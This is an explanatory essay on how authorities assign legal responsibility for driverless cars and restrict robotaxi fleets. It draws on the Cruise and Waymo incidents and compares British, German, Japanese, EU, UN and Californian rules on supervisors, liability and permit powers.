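Cruise was Waymo's main rival in San Francisco in 2023. That August, days after the state let it offer paid rides around the clock, its cars blocked emergency responders and one collided with a fire engine. The DMV persuaded the company to halve its fleet. Outsiders had no good way to judge how dangerous the cars were. Teoh and colleagues later found 41 driverless Cruise crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police, but they could not calculate a crash rate without Cruise's mileage.

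On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and fled, and the impact threw the pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit the pedestrian and stopped, then moved off again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet (6 metres), which probably made the injuries worse.

According to the California State Assembly's account, the DMV withdrew Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused the video before the part where its car dragged a pedestrian. The events before the pause could have happened to a careful driver, because somebody else caused the first impact and the pedestrian landed in front of the Cruise car. But the Cruise car alone was at fault for then dragging the pedestrian 20 feet. A person who has just hit somebody would normally get out and look before driving on.

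A human driver might also have lied about the crash, but would not usually own the best recording of it. Cruise had the car's cameras, its logs and the engineers who could interpret them. The coded parts of a federal crash report would not have replaced the missing video. They record the worst injury, any airbag deployment and the car's movement before the crash, which could all be the same with or without the dragging. Only the written account, which also comes from the company, can describe what the car did afterwards.

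Cruise never got its driverless permit back, General Motors stopped funding the company, and the robotaxi service did not return. That outcome gives other companies a strong reason to be open with regulators, at least when they expect the truth to come out anyway. In its May 2026 notice, NHTSA rejected proposals for independent checks on crash reports, because checks would delay the reports and the agency can investigate when it has doubts. But the agency may have no reason to doubt a report that leaves out the worst part of a crash.

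### The child in Santa Monica

When an empty Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, investigators had some evidence that did not come from the company. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) draws on footage from a school's surveillance camera as well as from the car. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign near the school. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo car was coming the other way at 17 mph. It braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb, and did not need an ambulance.

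Waymo said the car had slowed to about 6 mph by the time it hit her, according to Hawkins. It also argued, based on a model, that an attentive human driver would have hit her harder. The NTSB's preliminary account includes neither an impact speed nor a comparison with a human driver.

A rough calculation shows that the claim is plausible. If the car braked at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, it needed 3.6 metres to slow from 17 mph to 6 mph. A driver who braked equally hard but three-tenths of a second later would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. Most people would react at least that much later than a computer, so on reaction time alone the machine probably did better. But because tenths of a second change the result so much, it depends heavily on the model's assumption about when a person would have noticed the danger.

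The approach speed matters just as much. A car that began braking at the same point from 15 mph would have needed 3.2 metres to stop and would not have touched her. A comparison that starts both drivers at 17 mph does not address whether a careful person would have driven that fast past a line of parents dropping off children.

The speed limit where the car hit her was 25 mph, so 17 mph was legal there. But the limit was 15 mph until about 40 feet before that point, and the car had left that stretch roughly two seconds earlier. NHTSA opened an investigation (*ODI Resume*, 2026) into whether the car used appropriate caution so close to a school at drop-off time, and whether it kept to the posted limits.

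## Who answers in law for a vehicle with no driver?

Most traffic law imposes duties on drivers. If a taxi runs a red light, the police ticket the driver, and if the taxi hurts somebody, a court first asks what the driver did wrong. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which binds most European countries, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. Since July 2022, an amendment has let an automated driving system (ADS) meet that requirement where national law allows it. Each country still has to decide who is legally responsible in place of the driver.

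A taxi driver can talk to the police, move the car and be punished for an offence, and has insurance to pay anyone who gets hurt. Without a driver, the law can give each of these responsibilities to someone different, and countries have divided them differently.

### Britain's two companies

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* gives the driver's responsibilities to companies. Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", which is generally responsible for ensuring that the vehicle keeps passing a legal test of self-driving. In its guide *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the law firm CMS expects this to be the manufacturer or developer in most cases. If nobody on board has to be ready to drive, the journey also needs a licensed "no-user-in-charge operator", which is generally responsible for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. Both must be of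 good repute, financially sound and competent. A company like Waymo, which develops its own software and runs its own fleet, could presumably hold both roles.

To pass the test, a vehicle must be able to travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it "with a view to immediate intervention". A company therefore cannot pass by having remote staff watch each car, ready to brake. The government's safety principles must aim for at least the standard of "careful and competent human drivers", which is stricter than the average-driver benchmark in most crash studies. Under the Act, a vehicle travels "legally" if its risk of breaking traffic law is acceptably low, so the risk need not be zero.

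If a company breaks the rules, the government can issue notices where road users suffer loss, damage, or even "inconvenience" or "annoyance", according to CMS. This could cover a blocked street where nobody was hurt. Withholding safety information from the regulator, or giving it false safety information, is a crime under the Act. An injured person claims from the vehicle's insurer under the earlier Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, and the insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

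Much of this is not yet in operation. The two company roles depend on further regulations, and Carrilho (2026) gives 2027 as the government's target for full implementation. The rules on permits for passenger services came first, on 15 May 2026, but without the section on civil penalties for breaking them (Digital Policy Alert, *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*, 2026). A permit can last up to five years. During the pilot period, any safety driver on board needs a taxi or private hire licence (Digital Policy Alert, *Department for Transport published government response to consultation on automated passenger services*, 2026).

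### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany has allowed Level 4 vehicles since 2021, in operating areas that the authorities approve. Its law names a person as well as a company. The technical supervisor (*Technische Aufsicht*) is an individual who can approve manoeuvres and switch the automated driving off from outside the vehicle. Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages' *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a briefing from the German parliament's research service, sets out how the vehicle and the supervisor must work together:

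- When the vehicle has stopped in a minimal risk condition, it proposes possible manoeuvres to the supervisor and sends the data needed to judge them.
- If the supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the vehicle must refuse it.
- The supervisor or a passenger can switch off the automated driving at any time, and the vehicle then brings itself to a minimal risk condition.
- If the radio link fails, the vehicle must do the same without waiting for anybody.

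German law defines the minimal risk condition as a stop in the safest possible place with the hazard lights on. This is close to the definition Smith wants SAE to adopt. A car that could still steer but stopped in the middle of an elevated road, as may have happened in Wuhan, would probably not meet it.

The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), the ordinance that fills in the details of the law, requires the supervisor to have a degree in engineering or an equivalent technical qualification, training from the manufacturer and a driving licence. The supervisor may use helpers without a degree if they have three years' experience in transport or the motor trade. These helpers must also train with the manufacturer every year and pass a practical test that includes simulated breakdowns.

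German law requires the supervisor to find out why a vehicle entered a minimal risk condition and whether it needed to, and to record the answer, before letting it leave that condition. If the stopped vehicle endangers traffic, somebody must clear it from the road before the supervisor investigates. This rule should stop staff from restarting a faulty car without checking it, but it would be slow to follow in a mass failure. If Waymo's 1,593 long stops during the San Francisco blackout counted as minimal risk conditions, German law would have required a recorded investigation for each one.

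Most of the other duties fall on the vehicle's keeper (*Halter*), the person or company that runs it. The keeper must check each vehicle every day, starting with a test drive, and inspect it fully every 90 days. In *Das Gesetz zum „autonomen“ Fahren in Deutschland*, Kleemann and Arzt (2021) observe that a private owner could hardly do all this. The bill submitted to the German Bundestag assumed that private citizens would not be keepers of such vehicles in the foreseeable future.

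The keeper is also liable for injuries regardless of fault, up to €10 million, and a software failure is normally no defence. The victim can claim directly from the keeper's insurer. The insurer may then try to recover the money from the manufacturer, but often fails because it cannot get the data or prove a software fault. The supervisor is liable only if somebody proves negligence, whereas German law presumes an ordinary driver was at fault until the driver proves otherwise.

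Germany's detailed law on remote supervision is in force, but by late April 2026 no vehicle there had a Level 4 operating permit, so the country had no experience of remote supervision in regular service. Companies were still running trials, and a trial permit for autonomous driving requires the technical supervisor to be on site.

### Japan's permit holder

Japan amended its Road Traffic Act to allow driverless services from April 2023. To get a permit, a company submits a plan of where and how it will operate to the prefecture's public safety commission, which oversees the local police. The first permit went to a small shuttle service in the town of Eiheiji.

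The permit holder must appoint a supervisor, who either rides in the vehicle or monitors it remotely, and must have staff who can go to the scene of a crash. The supervisor is not a driver and does not have to steer. If the monitoring equipment stops working, the supervisor must end the automated trip. After a crash, the supervisor must alert the emergency services and send somebody to the scene. The requirement to send somebody fills a gap left by remote assistance in the Santa Monica crash.

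In Japan, injured people claim from the party that runs the vehicle for its own benefit, which in this case is the company. Compulsory insurance covers part of the cost. To avoid liability, the company must prove, among other things, that it took due care and that the vehicle had no defect.

### Rules for the vehicle in Europe and at the United Nations

The European Union approves vehicles but leaves traffic offences to its member states. Since 2022, manufacturers have been able to get an ADS approved for the whole Union, but only for small series of up to 1,500 vehicles a year. The approval covers what the vehicle can do, but not who takes the call when a member state's police phone about it.

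EU law offers more on compensation. A new product liability directive treats software as a product, so a person hurt by defective driving software can claim from its manufacturer. It also makes a defect easier to prove where the technology is too complex for the victim to explain. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it applies only to products that go on the market after that date.

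On 24 June 2026, the vehicle standards forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe adopted a regulation for automated driving systems. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), it requires manufacturers to have a safety management system and to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for its intended use. The regulation covers buses and lorries as well as cars (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

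The new UN regulation on driverless vehicles is not yet in force, although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) makes the change sound complete. A formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the countries in the underlying agreement six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027. The United States is not a party to that agreement, and its manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Where the regulation applies, each country will still need its own law on who is legally responsible for a particular trip.

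### California's ticket for a car without a driver

In the United States, the federal government regulates the vehicle and the states regulate driving. NHTSA can exempt a Zoox vehicle from the rules on windscreen wipers, but it does not decide who gets the ticket if the vehicle runs a red light. States have answered that question differently. Texas decided in 2017 to treat the owner of the automated driving system as the vehicle's operator under traffic law.

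Until this year, it was unclear who answered in law for a driverless car's traffic violations in California. From 1 July 2026, a police officer who sees a driverless car commit a moving violation can issue a "notice of AV noncompliance" to its manufacturer. A spokesperson for the state's DMV told the Miami Herald that the notices were meant "to address the gap in how moving violations are handled". The manufacturer must pass the notice on to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 in some cases, and can lose its permit if it does not, according to California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicles Noncompliance* (2026). The Washington Times (2026) reports that the DMV then investigates and decides what the company must correct.

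FOX 11 Los Angeles' *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'* describes these citations as "mirroring the consequences faced by human drivers". But the notice doesn't carry a fine, as a driver's offence would, and its effect depends on how the DMV responds. This may be a better way to regulate fleets, since a fine of a few hundred dollars would hardly matter to a company with thousands of cars, but an order to correct its software would.

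The same rules require a telephone line that connects emergency crews to a human operator within 30 seconds, according to Particle.news' *California Will Let Police Ticket Driverless Cars Starting July 1*. Waymo's hotline fell far short of this during the San Francisco blackout. Officers must also be able to speak to remote staff through the car.

Injured people rely on ordinary state law. They claim from the company or its insurer, and if it refuses to pay, they generally have to prove negligence or a defect. California requires manufacturers to have $5 million in insurance or an equivalent guarantee, which should cover most claims. Evidence may be harder to get, because the company holds the logs.

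| Regime | Who must be reachable | What they must be able to do | Who faces penalties | Who pays for injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain (not fully in force) | The licensed operator | Detect problems on the journey and respond | The self-driving entity and the operator | The insurer, which can then recover from others |
| Germany (in force) | The technical supervisor | Approve manoeuvres and switch off the automated driving | The keeper, the manufacturer or the supervisor, for their own breaches | The keeper's insurer |
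| Japan (in force) | The supervisor | End the trip if monitoring fails, and send help after a crash | The permit holder, and the supervisor for personal breaches | The company that runs the vehicle, and its insurer |
| EU vehicle approval (in force for small series) | National law decides | National law decides | The manufacturer, for breaches of the approval rules | National law decides, with EU rules on defective products |
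| UN regulation (not yet in force) | National law decides | National law decides | The manufacturer can lose its approval | National law decides |
| California (in force) | A human operator, within 30 seconds | Talk to emergency crews by phone and through the car | The manufacturer, through the DMV | The company or its insurer, under ordinary state law |

### A shuttle at a police cordon

Suppose police have closed a street with tape because of a gas leak. An officer lifts the tape to let an ambulance in. A driverless shuttle arrives behind the ambulance and sends a remote adviser the question "Is this road open?" The adviser sees the ambulance drive through and answers "Yes". The shuttle follows the ambulance at 10 mph and knocks down a resident, who breaks a wrist.

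None of the telephone lines would have prevented this. At 10 mph, the shuttle travels 134 metres in the 30 seconds that California allows for connecting the call. A geofence, a digital boundary around an area that vehicles must avoid, might have worked, because California requires fleets to clear such an area within two minutes. But the police would have had to set it up before the shuttle arrived. In Germany, a passenger who saw the tape could have switched off the automated driving.

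In Britain, once the Act is fully in force, the case would involve the duties of both companies. The self-driving entity could argue that its vehicle was right to ask for help and that the operator's adviser gave a bad answer. The operator could reply that a vehicle fit for the road should not drive past police tape because of a one-word answer. The regulator would not have to choose between them, because each company has its own duties and both may have failed. If one company held both roles, it could not shift the blame to the other.

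German investigators would start with the vehicle, which should have refused a manoeuvre that endangered people. They would then check whether the adviser was the technical supervisor or a properly trained helper, since nobody else may approve a manoeuvre. A keeper who had put an untrained person at the screen would be in breach. The states had seen that police orders could be a problem, and in the Bundesrat's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), their comments on the original bill, they asked for a specific clause on signals and instructions from police officers.

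Because somebody was hurt, German prosecutors could also consider a charge of negligent injury. They could charge only an individual, because German law allows regulatory fines against companies but not criminal convictions. The adviser would be an obvious suspect. Japan's police would deal first with the permit holder and its supervisor, but Japanese prosecutors can also charge an individual with professional negligence.

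In California, the officer would send the notice to the manufacturer. The adviser's mistake would not change this, because the ADS was still driving when it followed the advice. If the adviser had been steering remotely, the officer might have been able to ticket them as the driver. Responsibility for a traffic offence can therefore fall on a company or its employee, depending on where the disputed line between remote assistance and remote driving is drawn.

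The resident would probably get paid most easily in Britain or Germany, where the insurer pays without first establishing whether the adviser, the question or the software was to blame. In California, a company that disputed the claim could make the resident prove what went wrong.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the blame can fall on the nearest human operator, who had only limited control over what happened. The title refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to reduce the force on the people inside. In an automated system, the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it rather than a person.

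Elish's examples include Three Mile Island, where early accounts blamed the operators although their instruments had given misleading readings, and Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, so the pilots had to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practised. They made serious mistakes, but they did so in the kind of sudden handover that Bainbridge had warned about.

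The Uber crash in Arizona had a similar legal outcome. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The operator, who had been streaming a television programme on a phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Elish's argument applies whenever one person takes much more of the blame than their share of the control, even if that person did something wrong, as the operator did.

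Remote advisers are at particular risk of being blamed because their mistakes are easy to see. The agent's mistake in Austin was a single word, but many people probably contributed over months to the design decisions that made it so dangerous. An investigator can find the adviser's error in minutes, and the company may have little reason to encourage a longer search.

As written, Britain's Act guards against this best. It puts the main duties on organisations that have money and control over the design, and it does not treat the adviser as a substitute driver. But the protection is incomplete because a prosecutor could still use the general criminal law against an individual, and the regulations on operators could later add personal duties.

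Germany takes a greater risk by naming an individual, but that supervisor has technical training, can switch the vehicle off and does not have to disprove fault. The vehicle is also supposed to catch the supervisor's most dangerous mistakes. The German model comes closer than the British one to satisfying the tracing condition, since one named person should both understand the system and answer for it. The helpers are more exposed, because they may approve manoeuvres without an engineer's training or any say in how the system works, and the criminal law applies to them too.

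Japan's law is somewhere in between. It gives the supervisor specific tasks, such as ending the trip when the monitoring fails, which are fairer to enforce than a general duty to keep the vehicle safe. But a supervisor can perform them only if the company provides enough staff and working equipment. California sends the ticket to the manufacturer instead of the adviser, but this helps only if the DMV examines the system's design as well as the adviser's answer. The EU and UN vehicle rules give remote workers no direct protection, but a claim for defective software can at least bring the manufacturer into a case that might otherwise hold only an employee responsible.

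If the law protects individuals completely and only companies can be at fault, a manager who knows that advisers cannot see the side of the road has less personal reason to act. Making a senior person with the authority to change the system legally responsible would address this better than making whoever is at the screen responsible. Even then, none of these laws would stop a company from dismissing the adviser and publicly blaming human error.

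## When can an authority restrict or stop a fleet?

An authority that issues a fleet's permit can restrict the fleet within days, even if its cars have not hurt anybody. For example, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state in November 2026. Authorities with no permit to withdraw can often do little more than ask. A year before the California ban, Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving near schools while children were arriving and leaving, and Waymo refused.

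A police officer can stop a single car, and a firefighter can sometimes move one. But if every car in a fleet has the same software fault, stopping one protects only the people near it.

### Six powers over a fleet

California's rules contain most of the powers a regulator might use against a fleet, though recall is a federal power. The table lists them roughly from mildest to most severe, based on California DMV's *Order to Adopt Title 13, Division 1, Chapter 1, Article 3.8*.

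| Power | Who holds it | What it needs | How fast it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand for information | The DMV | An incident of a listed kind, or a credible report of one | "A reasonable time", or less if there may be an imminent hazard |
| Notice of noncompliance | A police officer | A traffic violation that the officer believes they saw | The company has 72 hours to tell the DMV, or 24 if the officer marks it urgent |
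| Order to keep out of an area | An emergency response official | An emergency, but no proof of fault | The company must instruct its fleet within two minutes |
| Limit on a permit | The DMV | A breach of the rules, an unreasonable risk or an imminent hazard | After 30 days' notice, or at once for an imminent hazard |
| Recall | The manufacturer, or NHTSA if it orders one | A safety defect | Weeks in Waymo's software cases, and longer if NHTSA has to prove the defect |
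| Suspension or revocation | The DMV | Much the same grounds as for a limit | After 30 days' notice, or at once in the most serious cases |

A demand for information, the first item in the table, can lead to the suspension of a company's permit. A video on social media can be enough to justify a demand, and the DMV can then require the company to identify every incident of the same type and the software version involved in each. If the company does not answer, the DMV can start the process of suspending its permit. If the company misrepresents safety information, as Cruise allegedly did with its crash video, the DMV can suspend the permit at once.

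Of these powers, only the order to keep out of an area lets local emergency services direct a whole fleet. Cars already inside the area must leave and no others may enter, according to Automotive Fleet, and a company that disobeys may have its permit restricted or suspended. The two-minute limit applies to the company's instruction, but the rule sets no deadline for cars to leave. A company has 30 business days to set up the system after an agency asks to use it. The rule took effect on 1 July 2026, so an agency that asked that day might have had to wait until mid-August, after the Fourth of July traffic jams.

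The DMV can limit a permit by reducing the number of cars, the area, the hours or the types of road, or by requiring a test driver on board. In August 2023 it had to persuade Cruise to halve its fleet, but the present rules let it order such a cut.

A recall applies in every state, but it does not by itself take any car off the road. The manufacturer usually starts the recall. NHTSA can order one, but it must first investigate and be ready to defend its finding in court, so it normally presses the manufacturer to start one.

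California's rules also let the DMV immediately suspend any vehicle with an open federal recall of its automated driving system. Waymo's latest freeway recall, filed on 19 November, still has no final remedy and appears to cover the company's whole fleet. On a plain reading, the DMV could have stopped every Waymo car in California that day without showing that city driving was dangerous. If the DMV used this power routinely, companies would have a reason to delay filing recalls until they had finished the repair.

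### The order of 11 November

The freeway ban was a change to Waymo's deployment permit, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). The DMV cited two incidents. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break, in which officers slow all the traffic behind them. A video shows an officer swerving in front of the car to make it slow down.

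Five days after the second incident, the DMV found that Waymo's driverless freeway operations were "an imminent hazard to public safety". A DMV spokesperson pointed to the construction workers in the closed lanes. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reports that the spokesperson also cited similar incidents on 18 May that had already led to restrictions and repairs.

The cars had not hit anybody, and Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". But the rules do not require a crash before a regulator can act. Their examples of incidents that may call for an urgent response include running a red light, as well as deaths and serious injuries. If a car keeps driving into lanes where people are working on foot, a regulator that waits for proof of harm will act only after somebody has been hit.

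Waymo's recall filing also suggests that the incidents were not isolated. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese report on the filing, gives the sequence of events. Waymo tightened the limits on its freeway driving on 6 November, after eight cars had entered closed lanes since 1 October. This first restriction failed to stop three more cars from doing the same on 9 November. Waymo added further restrictions over the next two days, and by 11 November all 4,488 vehicles had an interim remedy.

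Waymo also stopped its freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority. A spokesperson said the company did this on the day of the order (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The cars in those cities run the same software, and if one had injured a road worker in Phoenix, Waymo would have struggled to explain why it kept driving on freeways there after the California order.

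The order may not have changed much about where Waymo's cars drove that week, because Waymo was already restricting them. But in California the DMV now decides when they can return to the freeways, a decision Waymo had made for itself in the summer.

The public did not learn of the order until 17 November. Waymo's cars were off the freeways by then, so the delay probably put nobody in danger, but other states and Waymo's passengers waited six days to hear what California had found.

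A company can challenge an immediate restriction, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime. The company has five days to request a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days of the request, so a wrongly restricted company could lose nearly four weeks of business before its case is heard. The DMV's director, or an employee the director appoints, hears the case. Slower action against a permit depends on a test of "unreasonable risk", which the rules do not define, according to Inside Global Tech. The lack of a definition lets the DMV respond to dangers that nobody foresaw, but it also makes it harder for a company to know in advance what would make it lose its permit.

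Koopman approved of the order and called it "more of a firm hand than we've seen before", according to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). Riggs, who maintains that automated vehicles are safer than human drivers, saw it as a chance to improve the technology. The California Teamsters, a union that represents drivers, want the state to go further and revoke Waymo's licence, according to SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up*.

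### What would get the cars back on the freeway?

Waymo has to give the DMV evidence that its driverless cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and "other roadway situations", according to CBS News. The DMV's rules require it to lift the restriction once it is satisfied. The DMV has not published a deadline or how many successful trips would be enough.

The rule of three shows roughly how hard this could be to prove. Waymo recorded 11 incursions in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. If the DMV wanted 95% confidence that a repair had cut the rate to a tenth of that, Waymo would need about 109 days without an incursion, at the same volume of freeway driving. A test fleet that drove a tenth as much would need about three years.

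Waymo could shorten the test by deliberately sending cars to work zones, and it says it is still testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel. But if a specialist takes over before a car enters a closed lane, the company would have to work out what the car would have done alone. The DMV will probably have to accept a mix of simulation, staged closures and supervised driving, and judge how realistic each is.

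The cars had not returned to freeways by early December. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*, an Italian report of 1 December, describes keeping them off freeways as the interim remedy for the federal recall and says the final remedy is still in development. Outside California, Waymo can decide when the final remedy is ready. NHTSA does not normally approve a repair in advance, although it can investigate afterwards, as it is doing with the school buses.

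### A school district without a permit

On 20 November 2025, a lawyer for the Austin Independent School District wrote to Waymo about its cars passing stopped school buses. The letter, quoted in Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026), describes one car going past a bus "while the student was still in the road". The district asked Waymo to stop operating around schools during pick-up and drop-off until it could ensure that the cars would obey the law. In December, the district said that Waymo had refused. Waymo said that its cars handled thousands of school-bus encounters a week, more safely than human drivers.

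The district issued citations, published its videos and sent its evidence to federal investigators, but it could not order the cars to stay away. The city could not do so either, because since 2017 Texas law has barred local governments from regulating how automated vehicles operate. The NTSB, which opened an investigation in January, can only make recommendations.

The state had few powers at the time because it did not yet require a special licence for driverless services. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that the state's 2026 regulations, introduced after robotaxis had blocked first responders, require licensing, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of fleets. The state can now restrict or withdraw a fleet's licence. If the Austin district made the same request today, it still could not enforce it alone, but it could take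 its videos to a state agency with power over Waymo's licence.

### What San Francisco asked for

California's cities do not control the permits either. Before starting a service, a company must notify the local authorities in writing of the roads, days and hours on which its cars will run, but it does not need their consent.

A robotaxi company needs a second state approval, from the California Public Utilities Commission, to carry passengers. In August 2026, the commission's staff approved Waymo's updated passenger safety plan for a larger service area and a new type of vehicle (California Public Utilities Commission, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). Cities can object at this stage, but the commission can overrule them, as it did in 2024 when Waymo asked to expand its service and use freeways. San Francisco agencies protested, and Los Angeles wanted a formal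 hearing on disputed facts. The commission paused the request for a few weeks, then refused the hearing and approved the expansion (The Verge, *California gives Waymo the green light to expand robotaxi operations*).

After the traffic jams on 4 July 2026, San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, wrote to California's transportation secretary that the state's rules did not adequately cover major incidents. According to ABC7 San Francisco, he asked for:

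- an override system that works when police and firefighters need it;
- more openness from companies before, during and after major events;
- proof that automated vehicles can handle large-scale incidents.

The state had already dealt with part of the first request. Since 1 July, its rules have required any override system to let police and firefighters stop or move the car, and have required the company to train them to use it. If the overrides failed three days later, as reports to the mayor suggested, the city needed the state to enforce the existing rule rather than write another.

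The third request goes well beyond the current rules. Inside Global Tech calculates that a company must complete at least 100,000 test miles before it can run ordinary-sized driverless cars commercially. A fleet could easily drive that far without encountering a blackout or a crowd of 100,000 people. Waymo replied to the letter that it had successfully supported some of the city's biggest events and was working with officials on the lessons.

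A bill in the state legislature, SB 1246, would address some of the same issues by setting requirements for remote staff, emergency response and technicians who deal with incidents locally. According to the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246* (2026), the state Senate passed the bill 27 to 9 before an Assembly committee heard it on 1 July.

### Should cities hold the permit?

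Washington, D.C., makes its own decision about driverless taxis because it isn't part of a state. In November 2026, a council committee voted 3–3 on a bill to allow them there by 2028, so the bill failed. It would have capped each company at 200 vehicles and all companies together at 800, according to Fox 5 DC's *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*. Waymo had been testing in the city with human drivers for more than two years.

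The best argument for local control is that cities face problems a national regulator might well overlook. Opponents of the bill gave motorcades and frequent protests as examples. City buses and fire engines also get stuck behind the cars, and these delays do not appear in crash statistics.

But local politicians may restrict a fleet for reasons other than safety. Ibrahim, in *D.C. Rejects Robotaxis To Protect Jobs*, argues that the bill failed mainly because of concern for existing workers, despite evidence that the cars could prevent injuries. One member who voted against it said he supported autonomous vehicles but worried about jobs. A council is entitled to weigh jobs against safety, but it should say so openly. Local permits would also be awkward in a region like the San Francisco Bay Area, where an ordinary ride to the airport crosses several cities that could each set different hours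 or limits.

### The federal government and the states

Companies that dislike dealing with many cities often feel the same about dealing with 50 states. Federal pre-emption, in which national law overrides state law, could give them a single set of rules. Under existing law, a state may not set its own standard for any aspect of a vehicle's performance that a federal standard covers. No federal standard covers how well an ADS drives, so states are still largely free to set their own rules.

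Congress has not settled how much power states should keep to regulate automated vehicles. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have stopped states from regulating the vehicles' design, construction or performance, but the bill died in the Senate. House members took up a new version in early 2026. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). San Francisco has also begun to raise its concerns about Waymo in Washington (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*).

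The case for pre-emption is that the software is the same in every state, so separate state reviews make little sense. NHTSA also has more engineers and sees incidents from the whole country. A company that had to satisfy 50 regulators might delay a useful safety update or leave smaller states without a service.

The events of November are a good argument against Congress taking away the states' powers without giving NHTSA similar ones. California restricted Waymo's permit eight days before the company filed its federal recall, and NHTSA issues no equivalent permit for most robotaxis. Without California's power over the permit, nobody could have ordered the cars off the freeways that quickly.

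Even a fairly narrow law could leave an order like California's open to legal challenge. Deciding which roads a fleet may use looks like traffic regulation, which states have always done. But lifting the ban depends on whether the ADS can recognise a construction zone, and a company could argue that this condition is a vehicle performance standard. A court might then uphold the ban but not the condition for lifting it.

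### What does it cost to stop a fleet?

If Waymo's cars prevent injuries, suspending the service would lead to more injuries. Waymo's figures for the main types of injury crash allow a rough estimate. Average human drivers would have had about 3.6 such crashes per million miles, and Waymo's cars had 0.6. If human drivers replaced every mile, there would be about three more injury crashes for every million miles of lost service. If they replaced only the miles with a passenger aboard, which are about half the total, there would be roughly one more. Some passengers would take a bus or stay at home, which would reduce the number further.

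This is a strong argument against suspending a whole fleet over a fault that affects a small part of its driving, but a much weaker one against a narrow restriction. If the pause Austin's schools wanted had removed 10,000 miles of driving a week (an invented figure), it would have taken about two years to remove a million miles, with between one and three additional injury crashes expected in that time. Waymo's cars passed at least 19 stopped school buses in Austin in about five months, and any one of those incidents could have killed a child. The district's request was reasonable, even if Waymo was right that its cars did better than human drivers on average.

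Accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added vehicles, but the rate per million miles is falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*. Suspending the fleet based only on the rising number of accidents could shift trips to human drivers who crash more often.

Nobody can do the same calculation for the freeway ban, because the main crash comparisons leave out freeways. The commercial cost is clearer, and Koopman expects the loss of airport trips to hurt Waymo most, since passengers can still reach San Francisco's airport on ordinary streets but "it's not a lot of fun". Some will accept the slower ride in a Waymo, on the kind of road where its safety record is best, while others will take the freeway with a human driver, who is much less likely to drive into a row of traffic cones but may be tired or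 looking at a phone.

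## Which proposed safeguards would give people real control?

Regulators usually order a fleet off the road only after a fault has appeared many times. Lawmakers and researchers have proposed safeguards that would work earlier. One way to judge a proposal is by whether it gives more information, time or authority to the person facing a problem, such as the agent looking at a school bus or the firefighter stuck behind an empty car. Some proposals would only require the company to name another person on a form.

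California's SB 1246 contained many of the main proposals at some stage, but legislators dropped or softened several of its strictest requirements before it became law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and most of it takes effect on 1 July 2028, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026).

### A minimum number of remote staff

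In March 2026, California's SB 1246 would have required at least one remote worker for every three robotaxis at all times, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026). An amendment later loosened this to one for every five, according to the California Legislature's *SB 1246 (Cortese)*. The official digest of the final law includes no ratio.

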